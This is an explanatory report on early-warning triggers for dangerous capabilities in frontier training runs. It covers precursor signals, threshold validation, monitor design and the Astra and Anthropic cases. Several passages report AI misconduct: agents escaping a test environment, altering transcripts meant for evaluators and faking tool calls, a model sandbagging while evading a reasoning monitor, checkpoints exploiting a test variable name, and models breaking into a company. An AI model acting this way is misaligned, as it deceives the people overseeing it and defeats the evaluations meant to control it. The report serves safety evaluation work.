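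Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training and compared it with changes in the networks' structure and behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, the estimates change at points that match known stages of development, but researchers have made these matches only after training ended. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. Estimating it requires many sampling steps around each checkpoint, so it takes more compute than a probe or an attention score.

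In 2026, Hennick and Corlouer proposed spectral warnings for four types of transition. According to Howe's summary, they report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler signals.

| Signal | What it measures | Record as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head (Howe) | One attention pattern | Three blind tests, with false alarms counted |
| Previous-token head (Dong) | One attention pattern | Six new models, without a false-alarm rate |
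| Batch and context size (Aoyama and colleagues) | Training settings | Fitted to finished runs |
| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | Parts of a known circuit | None, because it needs the finished network |
| Loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | First 400 steps of the loss curve | Compared with final accuracy, no date |
| Effect of update order (Xu) | Curvature of the loss surface | Lead times from finished runs, almost no negatives |
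| Cluster ratio (Yang) | Spread of the activations | Also crossed its threshold in all three runs that never generalised |
| LLC (Hoogland and colleagues) | Share of nearby weights that work equally well | None, matched to known stages afterwards |

### Capabilities with no known precursor

Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers analyse a finished mechanism, identify something that formed before it, and look for that precursor in saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues consider prospective forecasting of safety-relevant capabilities underdeveloped, and say early-warning signals need prospective tests before anyone can rely on them. Howe and Dong have run such tests for induction heads, but induction heads are harmless in themselves and nearly every language model has them.

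Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Helping someone make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human direction draws on many skills, including factual recall, planning and correcting mistakes. Each skill may have its own circuits, and the last circuit to form may differ from model to model. A precursor of the whole capability would have to be something that every way of acquiring it requires.

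Researchers know of a few other structures that form before an ability. Barez and colleagues describe attention patterns that follow grammatical structure and appear before a model does well on grammar tests, and circuits for recalling facts that form before factual knowledge improves rapidly. Suppressing the grammatical patterns delayed grammatical ability, which suggests that the ability depends on them. But these structures serve general abilities that any frontier model acquires long before it becomes dangerous. A circuit for recalling facts, for example, might be necessary for giving advice on growing viruses, but its formation would not indicate whether the model was close to giving such advice.

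Dong offers a systematic way to search for precursors. Soon after a capability appears, the researcher switches off attention heads one at a time to find which ones the capability needs, then goes back through the checkpoints to see which of those heads formed first. Dong's automated version of this method found the known circuits in 10 of 11 combinations of capability and model size.

This search has to happen soon after the capability appears. By the end of training, Dong's larger models had so many redundant copying circuits that switching off any single head made no difference. A more basic limitation is that the search needs a checkpoint that already has the capability, so studying the first dangerous model would reveal the precursor too late to warn researchers. They would have to find it in a weaker version of the capability, such as attacks on simple software, and show that the same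 structure matters for the dangerous version.

Models that lack a capability by design could help researchers find and test markers that precede it. Howe recommends that laboratories build a library of training runs in which a capability is blocked, and some suitable models already exist. Barez and colleagues describe a project called *Deep Ignorance*, in which researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. A developer could compare checkpoints from such a run with those from an unfiltered one. A structure that formed only in the unfiltered run would be a candidate precursor of that knowledge, but one that formed in both could not by itself be a reliable sign of it.

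Even a confirmed precursor might not carry over to the next model. The smeared-key models learned to use repeated patterns without a previous-token head, because the architecture performed that head's function. A trigger based on that head would not have fired when the capability appeared. Developers change their architectures often, and none of the forecasts here covers RL, which could produce a capability through another mechanism. After every major change to the architecture or training method, a developer should therefore confirm that the capability still depends on the precursor. Until it has done so, it should not postpone a full evaluation because the precursor is absent.

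## Setting the threshold and measuring how often the trigger misses

Before relying on a quiet trigger to postpone a full evaluation, a developer needs to know how often the trigger misses a new capability. Measuring this requires past training runs with known outcomes, and frontier developers have very few. A trigger with a perfect record on ten runs could still miss a quarter of the cases where a capability appears. Even so, validation is worth doing because it exposes bad triggers and helps the developer decide how far apart the backstop evaluations can safely be.

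### Deciding what counts as the capability appearing

Before looking at the signal, the developer has to define the event that the trigger should catch. The definition should be an absolute score on a named test, such as solving 40% of a fixed set of hacking tasks with a stated token budget and stated tools. Howe at first used a relative definition, half of the highest score a run reached, but switched to fixed scores after it failed twice. In one set of Pythia checkpoints, an outlying score late in training distorted the maximum and therefore the date of the event.

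The score that defines the event should be somewhat below the level at which the model becomes dangerous. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 40%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so an event at 40% is nearly three standard errors below a danger level of 50%. That margin covers noise in the test but not weak elicitation, which can lower the score by far more than ten points. In the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities drawn up around a conference of AI scientists, Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) write that better quantitative risk assessment would reduce the need for large safety margins. They call it an important open area of research, so for now the margins have to be generous.

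A binary search reduces the cost of finding when the event happened in an old run. Baherwani and colleagues tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then moved to the earlier or later half depending on the result. With 154 checkpoints, this takes at most eight tests. At $0.5m per full evaluation, the search costs at most $4m, compared with $77m for testing every checkpoint. The method assumes that a model keeps an ability after learning it. Baherwani and colleagues checked this for their tasks, but Howe found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training, with the score falling from 0.93 to 0.36. A few extra tests at widely spaced checkpoints would help catch such reversals.

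### Choosing the threshold and freezing it

The developer then gathers positive runs, in which the capability appeared, and negative runs, in which it didn't. Some negative runs stopped too soon, and an alarm in one of those may have been correct because the capability could have been developing. Howe therefore separates them from runs that learned the wrong structure and runs in which the capability was impossible. The same problem arises within a run. All five false alarms that Nghiem and colleagues counted came from fine-tuning runs that later became dangerous, so a developer who counted by run would have found no false alarms.

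Some of the runs are used to choose the threshold, and the rest are held out. Howe once tuned a forecaster with only one negative run and got a useless fit, so Howe now requires at least five negative runs on each side of the split.

Suppose a full evaluation takes two weeks and the developer has five positive and five negative runs for choosing the threshold. In the positive runs, the highest readings at least two weeks before the event were 0.35, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.51. In the negative runs, the highest readings at any time were 0.22, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40.

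| Threshold | Positive runs with less than two weeks' warning | Negative runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.35 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.30 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A threshold of 0.35 looks best on these runs, but it leaves no margin. If the next positive run is like the previous five, there is a 1 in 6 chance that its reading will be the lowest of the six, and the trigger would then fire too late. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 reduces that risk but adds another false alarm.

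The extra evaluations are usually worth their cost. In the earlier cost example, with a backstop evaluation every 7.1 months, a crossing that the trigger misses goes unnoticed for about 3.5 months and adds about $7.1m of expected harm. A $0.5m evaluation is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is true exceeds about 7%. Howe capped false alarms at 5% and then maximised lead time, which is a reasonable way to compare forecasting methods. But a developer guarding against a dangerous capability should limit misses first. Barez and colleagues reason the same way about predicting which texts a model will memorise, because a missed prediction means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run.

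Once the threshold is chosen, the developer freezes it, along with the code that computes the signal, the checkpoint schedule and the definition of the event. The developer then scores the trigger once on the untouched runs. If anyone changes the rule after seeing that score, those runs have become part of the tuning and the developer needs new ones. The temptation to change the rule can be strong, because results can vary widely between models. Nghiem and colleagues fitted three types of model to the same seven measurements and reported miss rates of 1.8%, 2.3% and 16.6% on the same held-out checkpoints. A developer who chose the model with the lowest miss rate from those results would need new runs to measure its miss rate fairly.

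### Reporting misses, false alarms and lead time together

A trigger uses one threshold, but AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, so two monitors with the same AUROC can have different error rates in use. Two of the simpler monitors that Nghiem and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.939. One measured movement towards an "evil" persona, and it missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe ones. The other measured movement along the main direction in which fine-tuning shifted the seven traits, and it missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe ones.

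Rank correlation can mislead in a similar way. Training loss ranked Howe's runs as well as the precursor did but gave almost no warning. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by correlation alone, but later called that design wrong.

The miss rate also depends on whether you count checkpoints or runs. The best monitor in Nghiem and colleagues' study missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints. But a trigger has to fire by the time the model crosses the threshold, and it fired later than that in four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. That is a miss rate of 17% per run, and with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 34%.

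Missing a model that barely crosses the threshold is also much less serious than missing one far past it. In the same researchers' test on extreme sports, all six missed checkpoints had misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, just over the 6% threshold. A validation report should therefore give the number of positive and negative runs, the misses and how far past the threshold each one was, the false alarms, and the median and shortest lead times.

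### What a clean record proves

If a trigger misses a share m of crossings, the chance that it catches every one in n independent positive runs is (1 − m)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

The same formula applies to false alarms in negative runs. Howe's final rules raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, so the true rate could still be up to about 8.7%. In the first two blind tests, the alarm came before the capability in all 20 successful runs, so the miss rate could still be up to 13.9%.

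The last column of the table shows how this affects the backstop. It uses the inputs from the earlier cost example, where the best interval without a trigger was 2.2 months.

| Positive runs, none missed | Miss rate could be as high as | Backstop interval at that miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 2.8 months |
| 5 | 45% | 3.3 months |
| 10 | 26% | 4.4 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7.3 months |
| 59 | 5.0% | 10 months |
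| 299 | 1.0% | 22 months |

Showing that a trigger misses fewer than 1% of crossings takes 299 positive runs without a miss, or 473 with one miss. No frontier developer will have that many. With five positive runs and no misses, a developer can extend the interval between backstop evaluations from 2.2 to 3.3 months, which is a modest saving. Planning with the observed miss rate of zero would imply never running the backstop, and overestimating a trigger's reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

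Counting many skills per run gives more data, but skills learned in the same run share data, architecture and training settings, so a trigger that fails for one may fail for others. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of events by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of events per run and ρ is the correlation between them. For example, five runs with 20 skills each give 100 events. If the trigger missed none of them and they were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 3%. With ρ = 0.3, the 100 events are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the bound is 18%. Checkpoints from the same run need the same correction, and they resemble each other even more closely.

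### Smaller models, earlier generations and blocked runs

Training dozens of small models takes little compute, so they are useful for testing whether a signal tracks anything and whether the code that computes it works. Some of these runs can also serve as negatives, where the capability never appears. Several of the smallest Pythia models never learned Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task, although longer training might have changed that. But small models never acquire the dangerous capability, so they can't show how often the trigger would miss it. Their lead times don't carry over to larger models either, because larger models tend to learn earlier. Barez and colleagues cite a study of Pythia models trained from different random seeds, in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages but some runs differed substantially. Those unusual runs are the most likely to produce a miss,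 and a handful of runs may not include any.

Earlier generations of the developer's own models are closer to the case that matters because they had real abilities in hacking or biology. If the developer saved their checkpoints and activations, it can replay the trigger on them. But each generation is usually a single run, trained with a different recipe from the next. If four generations each crossed a threshold and the trigger would have caught all four, the miss rate could still be 53%, even if we generously assume that the next model will resemble the last four.

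Deliberately blocked runs can fill the gap in negative examples, but developers can't use them to measure misses, however many they collect, because the capability never appears in them. Howe argues that developers could in principle make blocked runs at any scale by removing the training data that the capability needs or by changing the architecture. At frontier scale, however, a blocked run would cost about as much as a real one. The set also has to include runs in which the precursor is useful for something else, because Howe's simplest rule failed every time on such runs.

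### Why triggers miss

Some capabilities have no known marker, so the developer has no signal designed to detect them. Suppose a framework lists eight dangerous capabilities that are equally likely to appear, and the developer has triggers for five of them that each catch 90% of crossings. The overall catch rate is only 56%. Barez and colleagues warn against treating partial coverage as complete in the study of model internals, where a team might examine 30% of a model's computations, find no circuit for deception, and conclude that there is none. They recommend stating how much of the model an analysis covered. A developer using triggers can do the same by listing every capability in the framework next to the signal that covers it, and leaving the entry blank where there is none. Capabilities with a blank entry need to be evaluated at the backstop interval that would apply without any trigger.

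A model can also gain a capability after the signal was last useful, through post-training, better tools or more computing at the time of use. For example, models solved more of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks when only the token limit was raised. Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open problem to predict what better prompting or fine-tuning could bring out. The developer should therefore extend the trigger to every training stage, and should retest the model and redo the validation whenever elicitation improves. Suppose a trigger fired on day 20 of an old run and the model passed the test on day 30. The developer would have counted this as a hit with ten days' warning. If better tools show that the day-18 checkpoint could already have passed, it was a miss, because the trigger fired at least two days late.

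Changes to the training recipe cause misses even when the capability and its marker stay the same. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed more when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, because the activations finished shifting within 10 steps instead of about 60 and the old readings no longer corresponded to the same behaviour. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not fix this. Recalibration did work for longer training runs, where the monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint once they added a long harmless run and some information about the training step to the calibration data.

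The most accurate monitor on familiar runs may be the most fragile on new ones. The random forest had missed only 1.8% on familiar runs, but it missed everything on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A linear model that had done much worse on familiar runs missed 34.5% on Qwen. Howe saw a similar trade-off in the grokking experiments, where a new training method disrupted the features that had kept false alarms low. Under the same change, a rule that took its range for the size of the weights from earlier theory, instead of fitting it to the runs, kept a median lead time of 12,400 steps and missed nothing. That approach requires understanding the mechanism, which is rarely possible for dangerous capabilities. Without that understanding, the developer has to validate the trigger again after each major change, and until then evaluate at the backstop interval for a model with no trigger.

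Training can also make the signal less reliable, for example when a developer rewards the model for a good probe score. The model might also interfere with the signal. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a framework for judging internal signals by the decisions they lead to, cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. The agents tried to alter transcripts that they thought an evaluator would read, and faked some tool calls, but showed little interest in changing written reasoning that they didn't expect anyone to log. This is another reason to keep the trigger's own signal out of training, though it doesn't show that activations are tamper-proof.

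The labels themselves may also be too low. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can internally represent the difference between a test and real use. Such a model may score below its real ability on the test used to date the event.

### What combining signals buys

Two signals can catch more than one, if they miss different cases. Suppose each catches 80% of crossings and the trigger fires when either signal crosses its threshold. If the misses are independent, both signals miss the same crossing 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so together they catch 96%. If they always miss the same crossings, the second signal adds nothing and the pair still catches 80%. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

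share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With both rates at 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the pair misses 12% and catches 88%.

If each signal raises a false alarm in 5% of negative runs, a trigger that fires on either signal will raise one in up to 10%. A developer with ten independent triggers for ten capabilities, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would get at least one false alarm in 40% of runs in which none of the capabilities appeared. If the two signals' errors are independent, requiring both to fire would cut false alarms to 0.25% of negative runs, but it would also lower the catch rate to 64%. Howe's combined rule required both signals and missed no crossings, because both rose reliably before copying appeared.

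If the signals tend to miss the same runs, assuming independence overstates the catch rate and leaves too long between backstops. In the running cost example, a catch rate of 96% would justify a backstop every 11 months, while a rate of 80% would call for one every 5 months. A few runs without a shared miss don't establish independence, since two signals with ρ = 0.5 have a 28% chance of showing no shared miss in ten positive runs.

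Signals of the same type probably share many of their misses. Two probes on the same activations can both become inaccurate after the same update, and two signals developed in pretraining can both fail during RL. Extra measurements can also be redundant. Nghiem and colleagues found that three of their seven traits, honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, led to the same decisions on the held-out checkpoints as all seven. Barez and colleagues recommend combining safeguards that work in different ways, which for a trigger might mean a probe, a short benchmark and a measure of RL compute. Until the developer has evidence about shared misses, it should plan the backstop around the better signal's catch rate alone and not rely on the second signal to catch more.

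### Four checks on an internal signal

An internal signal may also duplicate something the developer could measure without examining the model's internals. Erramilli proposes four checks, based on experiments in which a monitor selected requests to block or code to audit.

The first check is whether the model's outputs already contain the signal. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a requested action went beyond the user's permissions. A controller could block or escalate only a fifth of the requests, and Erramilli calculated each monitor's loss from the harm that got through and the unnecessary interventions. A probe on the activations, weighted by how serious each action was, had a loss of 2.155. The probe was unnecessary, because comparing the scores the model gave to its two possible answers, "block" and "allow", with the same weighting, had a loss of 1.744, and a perfect monitor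 would have had 1.740.

The second check is whether a classifier that reads only the input does as well as the probe. In the other experiment, which tested monitors for detecting backdoors (hidden flaws planted in submitted programs), the activations clearly added something. A classifier that read only the text of the problem and the code had an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.979 for a probe on Qwen2.5's activations. When 1% of the submissions had backdoors and the developer could audit 2%, the text classifier missed 9.05 backdoors on average, and the probe missed 2.65.

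The third check is whether the signal remains when the prompt doesn't ask the model for a verdict. On Qwen2.5, the probe worked best on activations from a neutral reading of the code and missed more backdoors (3.94) when the prompt asked for a judgment. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it missed more with the neutral reading (6.60) than with the judgment prompt (1.98). Developers therefore can't assume that the setup that works best for one model will work best for the next.

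The fourth check tests whether the signal works under the actual decision rule, with realistic numbers of attacks and limited resources. In the permissions experiment, an unweighted probe separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Its loss was still 3.334, because it used the limited interventions on unauthorised reading as readily as on unauthorised deletion. Weighting by severity reduced the loss, although it also lowered the AUROC to 0.954. Using one threshold for all requests caused another problem, because the probe scored some kinds of request higher than others. In the least familiar group, the output scores caught 69.8% of unsafe requests and the weighted probe caught 29.2%.

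Erramilli's monitors judged single requests to finished models, and the attacks didn't adapt to them, so their results are weak evidence of how well a training trigger would work. The checks carry over well, though. For a trigger, the outputs are the scores on a short benchmark, preferably including the probability the model gives to correct answers. The input is everything the developer knows without measuring the model, such as the training step, the compute used and the mix of data. A probe whose score rises steadily through a run might predict the capability no better than the training step does. The fourth check means replaying old runs with the real evaluation time and budget, and a separate threshold for each capability.

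### Whether cheap behavioural tests are enough

If outputs are often sufficient, a developer might not need internal signals. A short benchmark measures something close to the capability itself, reflects changes from RL as well as pretraining, and doesn't need refitting when the activations change. Barez and colleagues, who argue for studying models' internals, still call behavioural tests essential for quick screening and for deciding what to examine more closely. They also report that AI agents built to investigate other models have so far gained no clear benefit from tools that inspect internals over tools that only ask questions and read the answers.

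A model's behaviour can lag behind the internal mechanisms that produce it. Howe found a checkpoint of OLMo 2, after a billion tokens of training, in which the previous-token head had already formed but the model showed no copying ability. Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before an ability emerged and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of what the model needed was already in place while its answers were still wrong. The test couldn't have served as a warning, since it required the later checkpoint, but it shows that a failing score may be a poor guide to how close a model is to gaining an ability.

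Behavioural tests can also overstate a model's ability. Models reach the top score on a benchmark long before they have the broader ability it was meant to measure, and a single copy of the questions in the training data can inflate the score. A performance probe trained on those scores has both problems.

Internal signals don't always change before behaviour does. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor usually changed at the same checkpoint as behaviour, and the clearest cases of a lag involve elementary skills with known circuits. For a dangerous capability with no known precursor, internal signals haven't been shown to change earlier, so the short behavioural test should be the default trigger. An internal signal can be added as a second trigger, but an evaluation triggered by the behavioural test should run even if the internal signal is below its threshold.

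The value of adding the internal signal depends on how many of the benchmark's misses it would have caught, and how much earlier it would have fired on the crossings the benchmark did catch. If the benchmark catches 80% of crossings and the developer has ten positive runs, there will be only about two misses to compare. That is too few to justify lengthening the backstop interval, but much weaker evidence can justify adding a signal that costs a few dollars to read, as long as its false alarms are rare.

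## Running the trigger in a live training run

A trigger may give only a few days' warning, and a full evaluation takes weeks, so the developer has to decide before the run what to do once the trigger fires. The most workable plan is to tighten security immediately, run short automated tests every day, and run the full evaluation on the first checkpoint that does well on them. OpenAI did much the same in August 2026, when tests of its unreleased model Astra suggested that it might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, although no internal signal played a part as far as the company has disclosed.

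### From a reading to a full evaluation

A developer has to read the signal often enough that the wait between readings doesn't use up the lead time. If emergence comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, as Howe's proportional rule predicts, an alarm on day 50 gives as little as 5.5 days' warning. Weekly readings could use up all of that, but reading the signal every six hours would delay the alarm by six hours at most. It would also allow about six readings during a mid-training stage as short as Olmo 3's.

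For each reading, the developer should log the value, the threshold, the checkpoint, the training step, the compute used so far, the data mix and the version of the code that took the reading. If the run branches, each branch needs its own log.

A broken signal can look the same as one that has detected nothing. The developer should therefore treat a day without readings as an alarm, and regularly run the signal's code on an old checkpoint whose correct reading is already known.

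| Step | What starts it | Who can order it | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal reading | Every six hours, on every branch | Automatic | Nobody |
| Short automated test | An alarm, missing readings, or a new training stage | Automatic, or anyone in safety or security | The head of safety, in writing, if the reading was an error |
| Full evaluation | A positive short test, or the end of the forecast window | The head of safety | A board committee or similar body |
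| Backstop | A fixed date, the end of training, or a planned release | Automatic | Nobody |

Job titles matter less than making a test easy to order and hard to cancel. OpenAI has a similar rule for its misconduct monitor. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Teams can have longer to respond to a capability alarm, perhaps a day, but they should need the same level of proof to cancel the test. Cost and a tight schedule aren't grounds for a waiver, and the people responsible for finishing the run shouldn't be able to grant one.

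The short test should take no more than a day and cover the capability the trigger was built for. If the checkpoint has had safety training, the score has to allow for refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from a biology test with a warning level of 80%. Astra scored 63%, which would not have set off a trigger at that level, but it scored 90% if its refusals were counted as correct answers.

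Someone also has to read the transcripts. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, some intermediate checkpoints inferred that each question had a single right answer from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true".

A more worrying problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Astra's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to do badly. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch a model that tried to sandbag.

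A negative short test should therefore only postpone the full evaluation. If the short tests stay negative until the end of the forecast window, the full evaluation should still go ahead on the latest checkpoint.

Backstop evaluations follow their own schedule. In the running cost example, a developer with five past runs and no misses would set the interval at 3.3 months, so a three-month run could end before the first evaluation was due. Backstop evaluations should therefore also be due at the end of training and at the first wide use inside the company. If an alarm about hacking leads to a full hacking evaluation, only the hacking schedule resets, and the biology evaluation is still due on its original date.

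### An illustrative timeline

If the alarm goes off on day 50, the proportional rule predicts that the capability will emerge between day 55.5 and day 68, and Howe's median ratio gives an estimate of about day 59. These dates are only an illustration, because nobody has tested the rule on a dangerous capability.

A 14-day evaluation started immediately, on day 50, will probably find nothing, because it tests the day-50 checkpoint. It will report on day 64, by which time the model may have had the capability for more than a week, and a busy manager could easily take the result as an all-clear for the day-64 model. If the capability appeared on day 59, the developer would find it only with a second full evaluation, which would report on day 78.

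A lower threshold makes the alarm go off earlier but causes more false alarms. To have a result before day 55.5, the developer would have to start the evaluation by day 41.5, and it would still test a checkpoint without the capability. The extra days are useful mainly for booking experts, preparing tools and measuring how far the model is from the danger level.

Daily short tests speed up detection much more. If a test takes a day and a new one starts every day, the developer learns of a crossing within two days. A round of AISI's hacking tasks costs about $3,550, so 18 daily rounds would cost about $64,000, roughly an eighth of the cost of the illustrative full evaluation. The results are provisional, but evaluators can use them to choose which checkpoint to spend their two weeks on.

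Pausing on day 50 gains little, because the developer evaluates a model that lacks the capability, resumes training on day 64, and again has between 5.5 and 18 days until the capability emerges. The pause is worth its cost if the safeguards aren't ready and the team uses the time to build them. Otherwise it is better to pause after a positive short test, to stop an apparently dangerous model from becoming more dangerous. Two idle weeks on a cluster of 1,024 H100s cost about $0.86m either way, but a developer who waits for a positive short test pauses less often.

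Strengthening safeguards as soon as the alarm goes off makes a late answer less harmful, though it doesn't tell the developer anything about the model. The developer treats every checkpoint from day 50 onwards as if it had the capability, encrypting the weights, restricting staff access and isolating any run that can use tools. Monitoring also takes compute. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors.

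A combined plan might go like this if the capability appears on day 59.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 50 | The alarm goes off. Safeguards tighten, daily short tests begin and training continues |
| 55.5 | The forecast window opens |
| 59 | The capability crosses its threshold |
| 61 at the latest | A short test is positive. The full evaluation starts on that checkpoint, and training pauses if the safeguards are inadequate |
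| 75 | The full evaluation reports |

If no short test is positive by day 68, the full evaluation starts on that day's checkpoint, and its results are ready on day 82. If the alarm was false, the developer will have paid $0.5m for the full evaluation, paid for the short tests, and restricted access for 32 days. Staff may resent the restrictions most, so the developer should measure how much work they slow down. It should also keep testing occasionally after a negative result, because the capability may still appear later.

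### OpenAI and Astra

The best public record of a developer reacting to a capability alarm before release is OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026. It reports that internal evaluations over the previous few days showed significant advances in Astra's coding and cybersecurity abilities. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded the night before publication that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework.

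A model is at that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI described Astra only as an upcoming model and didn't say how far through training the tested checkpoint was. Some training remained, but the checkpoint was evidently late in development, because staff could already run it as an agent and the release came 27 days later.

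Before it had proof, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began isolating test environments, restricting network and tool access, and strengthening the encryption of the weights. It extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

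Some of the delay had a different cause. OpenAI had already begun to harden its systems after other models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It attributes a two-week pause in some RL training, including some of Astra's, to that incident. On 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. That run restarted on 28 August.

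On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. The evidence came from automated benchmarks and long tests that experts supervised:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a version with 20 more recent ones. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
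- In a test on a widely used browser, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the protected environment of a build that turned out to lack some security measures. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.
- In a test on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

The experts in the last two tests could step in for safety and check the results, but couldn't suggest ideas.

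An outside evaluation by the security company Irregular was less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own tests gave Astra up to 64 subagents (copies working in parallel) and many hours, which may explain some of the difference between the two evaluations. If so, a short test could easily have missed the most dangerous part of the capability.

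OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company revised the system card several times that month but kept the Critical rating.

OpenAI credits the finding to evaluations and expert judgment. In its posts on the case, it doesn't mention the loss, a capability probe or a circuit as the reason for testing. It was running activation classifiers at the time, but to detect misconduct, not new abilities. OpenAI hasn't said why it ran the evaluations when it did, so a signal such as the loss could still have influenced the timing.

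The case therefore supports using behavioural tests as the default trigger, and it shows that a company can act on a preliminary result within a day. The tests may still have come too late. OpenAI hasn't published when it last ran comparable tests on Astra, so the model could have had the capability for days or weeks before anyone tested for it. If the company kept its checkpoints, it could still test the older ones to find out when the capability appeared.

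### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Another way to make time for testing is to delay using a finished model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company won't use any model that advances the frontier in research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which Anthropic calls an experiment. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026).

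Anthropic's main purpose is to slow the process by which AI improves its successors, but evaluators would also benefit. They would have two weeks to test a model that had stopped changing, before it could influence the next one. The 14-day evaluation in the timeline would take all of that time, leaving none for fixing broken software or making a second attempt. Anthropic's former target for a comprehensive assessment was about a month.

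The wait also begins only after training, so it does nothing about a capability that appears halfway through a run. It doesn't prevent theft or stop employees from using the model for other purposes, either. Two of Anthropic's other measures cover more of the risk. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

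Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident prompted the delay. Preparing safeguards before pretraining starts causes the least disruption, since no training run has to be paused partway through.

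Critics consider the 14-day wait far too short. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a precipice. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is more positive. A model from Lifland's group suggests that Anthropic keeping to the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The six-week postponement, during which research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

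Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. That would be long enough for a full evaluation, a repeat with better elicitation and some outside testing, but not for a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

### How an outsider could check the trigger

A developer that controls the signal, the threshold and the log can make any trigger look good. It could raise the threshold when an alarm seems likely, or leave a waiver out of the record. An outsider therefore needs evidence the developer can't easily alter.

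Before the run, the developer can calculate a cryptographic hash of the file containing the trigger's code, threshold and test definitions. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. If an outside body holds the hash from the first day, the developer can keep the threshold secret during the run and reveal the file afterwards. If the file has been changed, its hash won't match the one the outside body holds. The developer can also send that body hashes of the log and the checkpoints each day.

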